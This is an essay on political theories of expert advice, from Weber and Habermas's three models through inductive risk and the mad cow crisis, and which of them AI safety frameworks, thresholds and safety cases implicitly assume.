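# Which theory of expert advice AI safety proposals assume

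## Three accounts of how experts should advise politicians

AI safety researchers have proposed that companies and governments tie their decisions about powerful AI models to tests, thresholds and written safety arguments. Anyone who drafts such a proposal has to divide the work between people who establish what a model can do and how dangerous it is, and people who decide whether to build it, release it or stop. Political theorists have argued over that division for about a century, mostly with other technologies in mind, and have named the main ways of making it. The people who draft AI proposals seldom say which one they are assuming.

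Politicians must decide matters that only specialists understand. Voters give a mandate to ministers, who usually know no toxicology, rather than to toxicologists. In *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?*, the sociologist of science Peter Weingart describes a dilemma between the legitimacy that comes from the vote and that which comes from certified knowledge. He doubts that any new institution will remove it.

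Suppose a manufacturer asks a government to permit a new sweetener. Rats that ate very large doses developed more tumours than rats that ate none, but nobody knows how many people, if any, would get cancer from the amounts in soft drinks. Diabetics would welcome the product. Whether to permit it depends partly on how much cancer would be too much, which science alone can't settle. Ministers face the same problem in practice. *European governance still technocratic?* (Fischer 2008) reports that in June 2008 the European Union's environment ministers agreed that the EU food safety agency's risk assessments of genetically modified organisms were insufficient, and that the German minister, Sigmar Gabriel, wanted someone to clarify whether approval was essentially a scientific or a political question.

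### Weber's official and politician

Most later discussion starts from a division of roles that the German sociologist Max Weber set out in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). In Weber's account, an official administers impartially. He objects to an order he thinks is wrong, but if his superior insists, he carries it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A politician, by contrast, takes sides and fights, and a political leader bears a personal responsibility for his actions that he "cannot and must not reject or transfer". Weber did not think that the virtues of one role carry over to the other. He held that officials of high moral standing make poor politicians, and he counted rule by civil servants among the faults of the German regime that had just fallen.

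Weber was writing there about civil servants who carry out orders, whereas a toxicologist on an advisory panel only gives advice. But his allocation of responsibility also applies to science advice. A minister who permits the sweetener cannot blame the panel for her decision, and a panel member who would have refused permission has had the chance to object. Writers on science advice combine this with another of Weber's ideas, value neutrality, which Fischer summarises as the demand that political values and interests stay out of the production of scientific knowledge.

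### Habermas's three models

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished three models of the roles of experts and politicians: decisionistic (or decisionist), technocratic, and pragmatistic (or pragmatic). Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, dates this typology to a 1963 essay, "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", which appears in English in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970).

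On the **decisionist account**, which descends from Weber, experts supply facts and means, while politicians alone choose goals and acceptable risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm that someone with authority is willing to allow. In the sweetener case, the panel would only estimate the risk, perhaps at most one extra cancer per 100,000 people from daily use over a lifetime. The minister would weigh that risk against the benefit to diabetics and decide. Her decision would stand even if the panel thought it reckless, because, as Fischer describes the model, politicians may ignore advice at any time without giving reasons. The model's main attraction is that everyone knows whom to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, decisionists treat political preferences as brute facts that argument cannot improve, so somebody has to choose,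 and voters then approve or disapprove at intervals.

On the **technocratic account**, expert knowledge determines the right policy and politicians only have to carry it out. Fischer associates the twentieth-century version with the sociologists Helmut Schelsky and Jacques Ellul. Its defenders argue that knowledge grows faster than politicians can follow, so only experts can understand a problem like the sweetener and find what Schelsky called the "one best way" to solve it. Nobody appears to set the goals, because technocrats treat aims such as economic growth, stability and security as objective necessities and debate only the means. In the sweetener case, the panel declares the sweetener safe or unsafe and the minister signs, which means the panel has also decided how much cancer the word "safe" allows. On this account, a minister who disagrees with the panel is mistaken, and the remedy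 for disagreement among experts is to find better experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas objected that this turns practical questions about how to live into technical problems and leaves the public with nothing to discuss.

Politicians who always follow expert advice are not necessarily working under technocracy, since they may be free to refuse the advice but find it convincing every time. Fischer treats the European Commission's old scientific committees on food as textbook technocracy, and he quotes the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, remarking in 1997 that it had never ignored a scientific recommendation. The remark suggests technocracy, but it doesn't show whether the Commission could have refused the advice, which is where the two accounts differ.

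On the **pragmatic account**, experts, politicians and the public revise both goals and questions in a continuing exchange. Habermas's reason was that values and techniques depend on each other. What people want depends partly on what is possible, and researchers develop techniques partly because somebody wants them, so neither side can finish its work before the other begins. Suppose the minister asks whether the sweetener causes cancer. The panel answers that the risk depends mostly on how much children drink. Diabetics' groups object that they care about how the sweetener compares with sugar. The minister then asks instead whether she could permit it for table use but keep it out of soft drinks, and the panel estimates exposure on that basis. On this account, disagreement is a reason to continue the exchange. The account gives less help when time runs out and the parties still disagree.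 Someone must then decide, and in a democracy that is presumably still the minister.

Hoppe (1999), in *Policy analysis, science and politics*, finds an idea similar to Habermas's in the work of Harold Lasswell, the American founder of policy science. Lasswell followed the pragmatist philosophers in picturing politics as a dialogue between expert opinion and that of a larger public. Fischer's own third model, which he takes from the sociologist Ulrich Beck and calls "reflexive", is also similar, but it includes lay people on scientific committees and precautionary action before there is proof. The pragmatic account doesn't imply either of these. For example, a government could let its experts and citizens reshape each other's questions and still choose to run a risk.

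All three are ideal types, and Fischer warns that none occurs in pure form. Sager used a written survey to apply them to the alcohol prevention policies of the Swiss cantons. A mixed arrangement performed best overall, with administrators dominating but keeping close ties to scientists. This suggests that a real institution or proposal may match one account on some points and another on others, though a study of one policy field in one country cannot rank the accounts.

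### The Red Book

The decisionist account became a working procedure in the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, partly to learn whether the scientists who assess risks should work apart from the regulators who make policy.

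The committee defined **risk assessment** as the use of the factual base to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and it broke the work into four steps. For the sweetener they run as follows:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause cancer at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of cancer change with the amount a person consumes?
3. Exposure assessment: how much do people consume, and which people?
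4. Risk characterization: what harm should the government therefore expect, and with what uncertainty?

**Risk management** follows, when regulators weigh the possible actions, combining the assessment with engineering, economic, social and political considerations. The committee said this stage includes value judgements about whether risks are acceptable and costs are reasonable. It recommended that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, and that assessors write down the basis for their choices so that outsiders could review them.

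So far the committee's scheme follows Weber's account. But the committee declined to put assessors and regulators in separate organisations, because it found no clear evidence that separation helped and expected it to make assessors less responsive to what regulators needed. It also wanted the two groups to communicate in both directions, which is a step towards the pragmatic account. And it conceded that the experts' work involves choices that data do not settle. For example, animal tests use higher doses than people consume, so assessors fit a curve to the results and extend it to low doses. The committee showed five curves that may fit the same results equally well but predict different risks at the doses regulators care about. Even the largest experiment on record, with 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often worry about risks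 as small as 1 in 100,000. The committee called the choices that bridge such gaps risk assessment policy. Philosophers discuss the underlying problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim when the seriousness of the error depends on values.

Two American episodes that the committee mentioned in passing suggest that classifying an arrangement requires asking who wrote the rule and who can suspend it, as well as who applies it. The Delaney clause, a provision of US food law, forbids any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Legislators set the acceptable risk at zero, and a laboratory finding was then supposed to settle each case. An official who applies the clause appears to be working in a technocracy, although elected politicians wrote it. Congress also made an exception for saccharin by passing a special law to keep the sweetener on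 the market.

### The AI proposals in outline

**Frontier AI** means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network without help. It has the same role as the rat study, and there is similar doubt about how well its results apply outside the laboratory.

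A **safety framework** is a company's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. These frameworks usually rely on **capability thresholds**, levels of AI ability at which the company must add safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A **risk threshold** is a limit on harm, expressed as a likelihood and a severity, such as no more than a given chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A ban on sweeteners that give rats tumours resembles a capability threshold, while a ceiling on the number of extra cancers in the population resembles a risk threshold.

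A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers can supply the argument and evidence, but someone must set the standard for "enough". An **if-then commitment** is a promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if they are not. As with the Delaney clause, experts check whether a condition is met, and somebody has already chosen the consequence.

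### Five questions for every proposal

The three accounts give different answers to five questions, and one can put the same questions to any AI proposal.

| Question | Technocratic | Decisionist | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which harms count? | Experts, in the course of the analysis | Politicians, before the analysis | Experts, politicians and the public, who may change their minds as they learn |
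| Who establishes the facts? | Experts | Experts | Experts, with questions and knowledge from others |
| Who sets acceptable risk? | Experts, often inside a word such as "safe" | Politicians alone | Politicians, after argument with experts and the public |
| May politicians decline the advice? | No, except by mistake | Yes, without giving reasons | Yes, but they should expect to argue for it |
| Can political judgement send experts back to reframe the question? | No | Politicians can order another study, but its findings do not alter their goals | Yes, and the goals may change too |

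Some of the questions distinguish the three accounts better than others. Nearly everyone assigns fact-finding to experts, so the second question is most useful for learning which experts a proposal would rely on, and whether they work for the company whose product they judge. The answers on acceptable risk and on declining advice separate the technocratic account from the other two. Only the last question reliably separates the decisionist account from the pragmatic one.

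AI proposals also raise a difficulty that Habermas did not have to face, because the person or body that receives the advice and decides is often a chief executive or a company board. The decisionist account still applies, since a prince can accept or reject advice as well as a parliament can. Fischer holds that, of the three models he compares, only the reflexive one requires an essentially democratic political system. A company whose leaders weigh their safety staff's findings and then decide for themselves is therefore decisionist in form, even though no elected politician takes part. The answers should record the form of the arrangement and, separately, who decides.

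### Attributing an assumption fairly

Few AI proposals name a theory of expert advice, so readers have to infer one and can easily infer too much. An explicit statement is better evidence than an omission. For example, a reader of the Red Book's definitions alone might conclude that the committee wanted assessors and regulators kept apart, but elsewhere in the book the committee wrote that the two should not be isolated from each other. An author who describes evaluations at length and never mentions a parliament may think that parliaments should obey the results, but perhaps more often the omission only reflects the author's topic.

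The intended reader also matters, because a text written for a company is weak evidence of what its author thinks about states. For example, a toxicologist might write in a sweetener manufacturer's internal rules that production must stop if a contaminant passes a certain level. She is telling the factory manager what to do, without addressing whether a legislature could set a different level. An article by her on food law would be far better evidence on that point than even many factory manuals.

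Stated ideals also need careful reading. Lasswell wanted policy science to be democratic, but according to Hoppe, the discipline that universities built in its name kept a technocratic purpose. An author's declared respect for democratic choice is good evidence of what the author believes, but the clauses that name who signs, who can refuse and who can reopen the question are better evidence of how the proposal would work. Where those clauses fit two accounts equally well, the fair reading is that the text does not settle which one the proposal assumes.

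## Theoretical objections to each account

### Facts, values and the technocratic account

As the sweetener case showed, science alone can't settle how much cancer is too much. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Holst and Molander treat this as a point of logic, because questions about how things are and what an intervention would cause are independent of questions about what anyone ought to do. A policy therefore needs a premise about values as well as facts. People often don't notice the value premise because everybody accepts it. Nobody asks a minister to justify keeping botulism out of tinned food, for example. The technocratic account does little harm in such cases, but it fails where people disagree about the goal or how much to give up for it.

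Holst and Molander cite the philosopher David Estlund's reply to technocrats who would also let people who know more about values decide questions of value. He argues that people will unavoidably disagree about who the knowers are, so rule by them could not be acceptable to everyone. Technical expertise raises a milder form of the same problem. Technocrats want to settle disputes by finding better experts, but a minister has to find them without being able to follow their arguments. She can ask who argues better, which side most other experts take, who has been right before and who stands to gain, but none of these clues is reliable. For example, agreement among experts means little if they have copied one another, and an expert with a financial interest may still be right. Every modern democracy depends on experts, so Holst and Molander want institutions that hold expert communities to account,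 rather than governments that manage without them.

Even where everyone shares a goal, the evidence may not favour one answer. In the lecture *Under what conditions can the interactions of scientific and political considerations*, Erik Millstone, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, cites estimates ranging from 0.22 to 1,144,000 extra cases of cancer among Americans consuming about 70 milligrams of saccharin a day. A minister who promised to follow the science could have used these estimates to justify either banning saccharin or leaving it alone.

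More research might narrow such a range, but it would not supply the missing premise about how much risk is acceptable. Millstone thinks the technocratic account lasted as long as it did because it shielded ministers from responsibility for contested decisions and raised the standing of their advisers.

### Inductive risk

The decisionist account avoids these objections by leaving goals to politicians. An older objection to it is that ministers may not know which goals to set until experts have told them what dangers exist. The Red Book's procedure addresses this by having the assessors report first, but it still assumes that experts can report the facts without making the politicians' choices for them. The argument from inductive risk is an objection to that assumption.

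Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument in its classic form. He set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human prejudices, because a defender of value-free science can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that good scientists suppress their prejudices. His own argument concerns the procedure of science itself:

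1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

Rudner wrote that we want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves that question.

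A little algebra makes the third step exact. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a product that is dangerous with probability *p*. Restricting a safe product is a false alarm and costs *A*. Allowing a dangerous one is a missed danger and costs *B*. Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have brought. Restricting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and allowing has an expected cost of *pB*. The regulator does better to restrict when

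*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which is the same as *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

Two regulators who agree completely about the evidence can reach opposite verdicts if they weigh the two errors differently. Suppose their best estimate of the probability of danger is 5%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (*A* = 1, *B* = 99), the cut-off is 1%, and the regulator should restrict the product, because allowing it has an expected loss of 4.95 and restricting it 0.95. If a missed danger is nine times as bad (*B* = 9), the cut-off is 10%, and the regulator should allow the product, because allowing it now has an expected loss of only 0.45, while restricting it still has one of 0.95.

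A scientist who reports only "dangerous" or "safe" has adopted some cut-off, whether or not she has thought about it. So have the people who test an AI model, if they have to say only whether it can help a novice make a weapon. A wrong answer either delays a harmless product or releases a dangerous one.

### Reporting probabilities instead

The obvious reply is that the scientist should report only the 5%. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that Rudner's conclusion follows if scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but denied that they should do either. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might want to inject it into children and a vet into pet monkeys. The evidence is the same for both, but a level of confidence that suits the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist who declares the vaccine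 safe or unsafe once and for all must therefore fail one of them, and applying the strictest standard to everybody would be wrong for the vet. If she gives both of them a single probability, each can apply their own judgement of how bad each kind of error would be. This is a very pure form of the decisionist division of labour. In the cut-off formula, the expert would supply *p* and the politician would supply *A* and *B*.

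Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. To state that the probability is 5%, he wrote, is to accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that his view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, which did not exist, and it did not resemble science as we know it, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

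Jeffrey may be right that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis. An adviser, however, has to report something and can be blamed for what she reports. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but holds that science advisers in particular must make value judgements, for deep-seated practical reasons.

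A more damaging reply concerns how scientists arrive at the 5%. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found inductive risk at three earlier stages of research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Her main case was a two-year study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats daily doses of dioxin and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on this study.

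Choosing the method already involves a trade-off. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false positives, which lead to needless regulation, but more false negatives, which leave the public exposed. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error only by improving the experiment, such as by using more rats, and a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Recording the data also required judgement. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rat livers three times, for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved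 the problem, because the livers of heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning and most of the borderline cases were among them.

The last stage was interpreting the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, which could equally mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold or that the study was too small. With 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected cancer in an extra 1% of them. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that assumed none, such as the United States.

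This affects Jeffrey's proposal. Suppose a cautious reading of borderline slides leads to a 12% probability of danger and a relaxed reading to 3%. If an official's cut-off is 10%, the pathologists' choice of reading settles her decision, and she can't correct for it if she sees only the final figure. Douglas thought that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, because errors have consequences, but that values are never evidence themselves, so scientists still may not find whatever they would like to find. She also limited the argument to research in which errors have foreseeable consequences outside science and the uncertainty is more than negligible.

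### Hedging

The dioxin case shows that small judgements had large effects, but not that the scientists had to settle them. They could have reported all three counts of the tumours, and *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists should generally leave such judgements open. Betz agrees that a scientist who must choose between unhedged claims under uncertainty cannot avoid arbitrary choices, but he denies that policy-makers need unhedged claims. Scientists can give ranges, run the analysis with several models and significance levels, say that an outcome is possible without saying how probable it is, or put a disputed assumption into an "if" clause. He argues on democratic grounds that elected institutions should choose a society's goals, and that they lose some of that power if experts build moral assumptions into their findings.

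Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists understand a process poorly and should report only that. In the middle states, they may know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, or its order of magnitude. In the highest, they can give a full probability distribution.

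Douglas objected in later work that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that judging it accurate enough is another value judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. He accepts that some doubt always remains, but argues that no policy-maker worries about such doubt.

Ward and Creel (2024) collect the rejoinders in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*. The most serious is that claims that certain are rarely useful. They imagine a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. Wide ranges cause the same problem for the cut-off formula. If scientists replace an estimate of 5% with "between 0.1% and 40%", the range contains both the 1% and the 10% cut-off, so neither regulator learns what to do. Other critics they cite argue that heavily qualified advice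 becomes too complicated for non-experts, that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible, that scientists make many value-laden choices without noticing, and that "beyond reasonable doubt" depends on a view of what is reasonable. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes that the IPCC's practice supports Betz at all.

Risk analysts have had a similar argument. MacGillivray (2019) wants to move value judgements out of risk assessment and into a structured decision analysis, where people can inspect them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

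Betz seems to be right that scientists can hand many choices back to politicians, but wrong that they can hand back all of them. A pathologist who flagged every doubtful cell would never finish her report, so she has to decide which doubts matter. But having to make such choices doesn't give experts the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. If they make hidden choices about it, a democrat has reason to want those choices disclosed, and perhaps made by someone else.

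### Risk assessment policy

Millstone proposes that politicians make the choices beforehand. The Red Book used "risk assessment policy" mainly for the assumptions that bridge gaps in the data. Millstone (2010), in *Technology Assessment Policies*, extends the term to all the non-scientific assumptions that frame an assessment. He and his colleagues divide these assumptions into three kinds.

Substantive policy determines which effects and kinds of evidence assessors consider, for instance whether they should look only at whether a sweetener causes cancer or also at its effects on appetite. Procedural policy covers how assessors work and report, including whether they meet in public and whether they must record dissent. Interpretative policy covers how much evidence, and of what kind, is enough to call a product safe or carcinogenic, and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger.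 The ratio of *A* to *B* is part of interpretative policy. In 2004, Millstone and others published a comparison of official assessments that had led to trade disputes. The assessments conflicted more often because the experts had answered different questions and considered different evidence than because they had interpreted the same evidence differently.

International food law already has a rule on this. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' food and health agencies founded in 1963, sets standards for food in international trade. Since 2003 its procedural manual has required that risk assessment policy be "established by risk managers in advance of risk assessment", in consultation with the assessors and all other interested parties. In July 2007 the member states agreed to do the same at home. Politicians and their officials would make choices both before and after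 the scientists' assessment, and the two groups would talk to each other throughout. This arrangement is decisionist, but it includes some of the two-way communication found in the pragmatic account.

Governments have mostly not followed the rule. In 2008 Millstone and others studied Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan, Argentina and Codex itself. The risk managers in each case gave some guidance, but none explicitly settled all three kinds of policy, and the assessors filled the gaps. In a 2026 lecture Millstone said the European Commission and national governments were still failing to do this.

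His best-known illustration is the review of the sweetener aspartame that the European Food Safety Authority published in 2013. Millstone, in *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?*, sorted the toxicity studies by whether they indicated possible harm and by how the authority had treated them:

| Studies | Reviewed | Treated as reliable | Treated as unreliable |
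|---|---|---|---|
| Not indicating possible harm | 81 | 62 | 19 |
| Indicating possible harm | 73 | 0 | 73 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the count alone doesn't explain it. The panel may have demanded more of alarming studies than of reassuring ones. Or the alarming studies may have been worse, in which case a fair panel would have rejected them too. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing studies of similar quality that had opposite results. Millstone favours the first. He says advisers are too often paid consultants to the companies whose products they evaluate, and give those companies the benefit of the doubt. If he is right about aspartame, the panel in effect gave great weight to avoiding false alarms, a choice that the Codex rule left to the risk managers.

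Policy set in advance cannot cover doubts that nobody foresaw. In Douglas's case, nobody designing the dioxin study expected pathologists to disagree over the slides. A minister can decide beforehand that borderline cases should count as tumours, but only if somebody has warned her to expect them. When a new kind of doubt arises partway through, the assessors must either settle it themselves or go back and ask the minister. The pragmatic account recommends asking, which is likely to be needed more often where the science is young, as it is for tests of AI models.

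### Objections to the pragmatic account

Going back and asking takes time. Hoppe describes a related school of policy analysis that treated each policy as a hypothesis and its implementation as an experiment that citizens could criticise. Opponents of the school complained that knowledge gained in small steps comes too slowly in a fast-changing world. This complaint is strong in an emergency, but it also assumes that waiting is neutral. While the parties talk, the sweetener is either on sale or not, so whoever sets the interim rule has already chosen which error to risk. A pragmatic arrangement therefore needs someone with authority to set a deadline and a default.

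The experiments did not always produce agreement, because citizens, officials and social scientists could interpret the same result through different assumptions. Donald Campbell, a leading advocate of the method, conceded that an experiment by itself is "no more than an argument".

Responsibility is a harder problem, because a minister and a panel who have rewritten the question together several times can each blame the other when things go wrong. Millstone makes a similar complaint about circular models of policy-making, in which assessment, management and communication all influence one another. On these models, it seems that nothing can change unless everything does, so a reformer has no place to start. Written records would help by showing who changed the question and when, though they could not show who should have had the final say. The UK Food Standards Agency, for example, tells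 the chairs of its advisory committees to keep a clear audit trail of how they reached a decision and where members differed.

Critics also fear that open exchange favours whoever can afford to attend. A sweetener manufacturer can send a toxicologist and a lawyer to every meeting, while the people who might get cancer do not know that they are the ones at risk. Hoppe reports that policy experiments led to a "cosy relationship" among reforming politicians, administrators and evaluators, who treated citizens as objects with no right to criticise. But the other accounts have the same problem. Millstone's complaints about industry influence concern panels of scientific advisers, many of them closed to the public. Opening a panel to other parties may reduce or increase that influence, depending on who attends and who pays for them.

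Habermas's model leaves largely open who should take part. Holst and Molander criticise scholars who think that "democratizing" expertise is enough to make experts accountable. They argue that this view neglects how well the experts perform and the need for some people to specialise. They draw on Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between people who can contribute to a field and people who know enough to talk sensibly with those contributors. An experienced civil servant or a campaigner for diabetics may belong to the second group without scientific training. This distinction gives a workable test for who can help a panel with technical questions, but it doesn't help decide whose values should count, because a person who would bear the risk has a claim to be heard even if she knows no toxicology.

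### The honest broker and regulatory science

Two writers have tried to repair the division of labour. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished several roles for scientists. An issue advocate tries to narrow the decision-maker's choice to the option she prefers. An honest broker sets out the range of options, with the scientific evidence on each, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as though it followed from the science, but he did not object to open advocacy.

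The broker improves on the plain decisionist adviser, because politicians often overlook options that experts could point out. Millstone similarly wants advice that is "plural and conditional", though he adds that ministers usually ask for a single recommendation. Inductive risk remains, since the broker must decide which options are worth listing and which consequences are too improbable to mention. A panel whose members hold different values might correct some of one another's omissions.

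Climate scientists have objected to the charge of stealth advocacy. RealClimate (2024), a climate science blog, argues that no scientist is free of values, so critics can use the charge to dismiss anything that any scientist advocates. Betz (2010), in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, rejects Pielke's complaint that the climate scientists James Hansen and Stephen Schneider had mixed politics with science. In his later paper, Betz allows scientists to recommend a measure if they state the values the recommendation depends on. This is a usable test for stealth, because a reader who rejects the stated values can reject the recommendation and still accept the findings.

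Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, doubts that advisers can keep the two apart even if they try. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the committees that advise American regulators. She concludes, in a passage Millstone quotes, that studies of scientific advisers "leave in tatters the notion" that an advisory process can stick to technical issues. She distinguished the committees' subject, which she called regulatory science, from ordinary research because it has to produce answers on a government's timetable, often relies on studies paid for by industry, and is scrutinized by courts and lobbyists. Scientists and officials in effect negotiate where the science ends and the policy begins.

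Jasanoff thought that a good committee could bargain over some of its findings and still reach what she called serviceable truth, meaning conclusions that satisfy scientists and support a reasoned decision without making the people at risk wait for a certainty that will never come. Her account is probably closer than the decisionist one to how successful panels work, and it explains why they can finish at all. But committees get much of their authority from describing the result as science. A minister can't tell which conclusions came from evidence and which from bargaining unless the committee also publishes a record of the bargaining.

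## What past cases of expert advice show

Jasanoff's serviceable truths come from committees that negotiate well. Britain's advisers on mad cow disease negotiated partly over what the government would accept, and ministers then presented the result to the public as science.

### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British officials first acknowledged in November 1986. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease, and there was no evidence that eating infected sheep made people ill. Government scientists soon found that cattle were getting BSE from feed containing the remains of other animals. But nobody knew whether people could get it from beef, which parts of a cow carried the infection, or whether there was a safe dose. No test could identify infected cattle before they fell ill. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *'Mad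 cow disease' 1980s–2000* quotes a senior official who told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to promote the farming and food industries and protect the public from unsafe food. When its chief vet first told his minister about BSE, he warned of the danger to exports and advised against restrictions. The ministry forbade its laboratory scientists to discuss the disease with outsiders. Officials decided against requiring farmers to report cases, partly because the public might conclude that the ministry knew of a danger.

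Ministers had a wide range of options. Removing visibly sick cattle from the food supply would have cost about £1.5 million up to mid-1988, at no more than £1,000 an animal. Eradicating the disease would have meant slaughtering nearly the whole national herd of about 12 million, at a cost of £12–15 billion. Intermediate options included banning meat from affected herds.

The choice depended heavily on cost, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that BSE would do £30 billion of harm if people could catch it, that slaughtering the herd for £12 billion would prevent all of this harm, and that removing sick animals would prevent a tenth of it. Under the cut-off formula, slaughter is worthwhile only if the probability that people can catch BSE exceeds 40%, but removing sick animals is worthwhile above 0.05%. A government could therefore have removed sick animals on a very slight suspicion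 that people could catch BSE.

In February 1988 officials recommended the cheap step, but the minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary explained that MacGregor wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from, that sugar beet growers were using the same argument for compensation, and that he expected the policy to hurt exports. Officials then advised ministers that they would need the support of the government's chief medical officer to leave sick cattle in the food supply. The chief medical officer learned of BSE only in March 1988, 17 months after the ministry, and insisted on an expert committee.

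The committee, under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, first met on 20 June 1988 and demanded the same day that sick cattle stop going into food. Its demand was met, although according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*, none of its four members had active research experience of diseases like BSE. It did not recommend controls on infected cattle that still looked healthy. Southwood said in 1996 that a ban on eating cattle brains had seemed "a no-goer", because the ministry already thought the committee's proposals pretty revolutionary. By one estimate, people ate 30,000 cattle that were in the later stages of incubating the disease between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, when a ban on brains and some other offal took effect. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE* (2000), the public inquiry under Lord Phillips later criticised the committee for not pointing out this risk. *BSE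 Crisis and Food Safety Regulation* (Beck, Kewell and Asenova, 2007) also finds a contradiction in the committee's report, which called cattle a "dead-end host" but advised manufacturers to keep high-risk material out of baby food.

### "Perfectly safe"

In 1987 policy-makers adopted the theory that BSE was a harmless version of scrapie. A later safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was similarly written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe. By 1990 the advisers on BSE were less confident than ministers. In May the government's new Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC) wrote that it would be unjustified to "state categorically that there was no risk to humans". It added that insisting on zero risk was not appropriate. On the decisionist account, that judgement about acceptable risk belongs to the minister.

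On 7 June MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, returned from Brussels, where other European countries had agreed to lift their bans on British beef. He told Parliament of "the clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe" (Hansard, 1990). He said that the government had followed its scientists' advice "in all particulars", and that a minister who accepted one non-scientific answer would have no reason to refuse another.

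Gummer could cite European veterinary scientists, who had unanimously advised that existing rules protected the public, and the chief medical officer, who had called beef safe. In everyday speech, "safe" often means that a risk is too small to worry about, and SEAC might have accepted the word in that sense. But "perfectly safe" implies a certainty that SEAC had told the government it could not give.

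Officials also changed what the scientists wrote. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on beef for the chief medical officer. In it, SEAC warned that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety and that the ban did not cover some offal that had occasionally shown low levels of infection. After the draft had gone round two ministries for comment, an agriculture official assured ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had been removed.

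The reassurance made it harder to take further precautions. In February 1990 slaughterhouse inspectors suggested removing the meat from cattle heads before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. This would have been cheap, and ministers were inclined to agree, but civil servants persuaded them that any new rule would lead to demands for others. People also took existing rules less seriously. In 1995 unannounced visits found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules on offal, and a representative of the enforcement staff said the staff had thought the rules were only for show.

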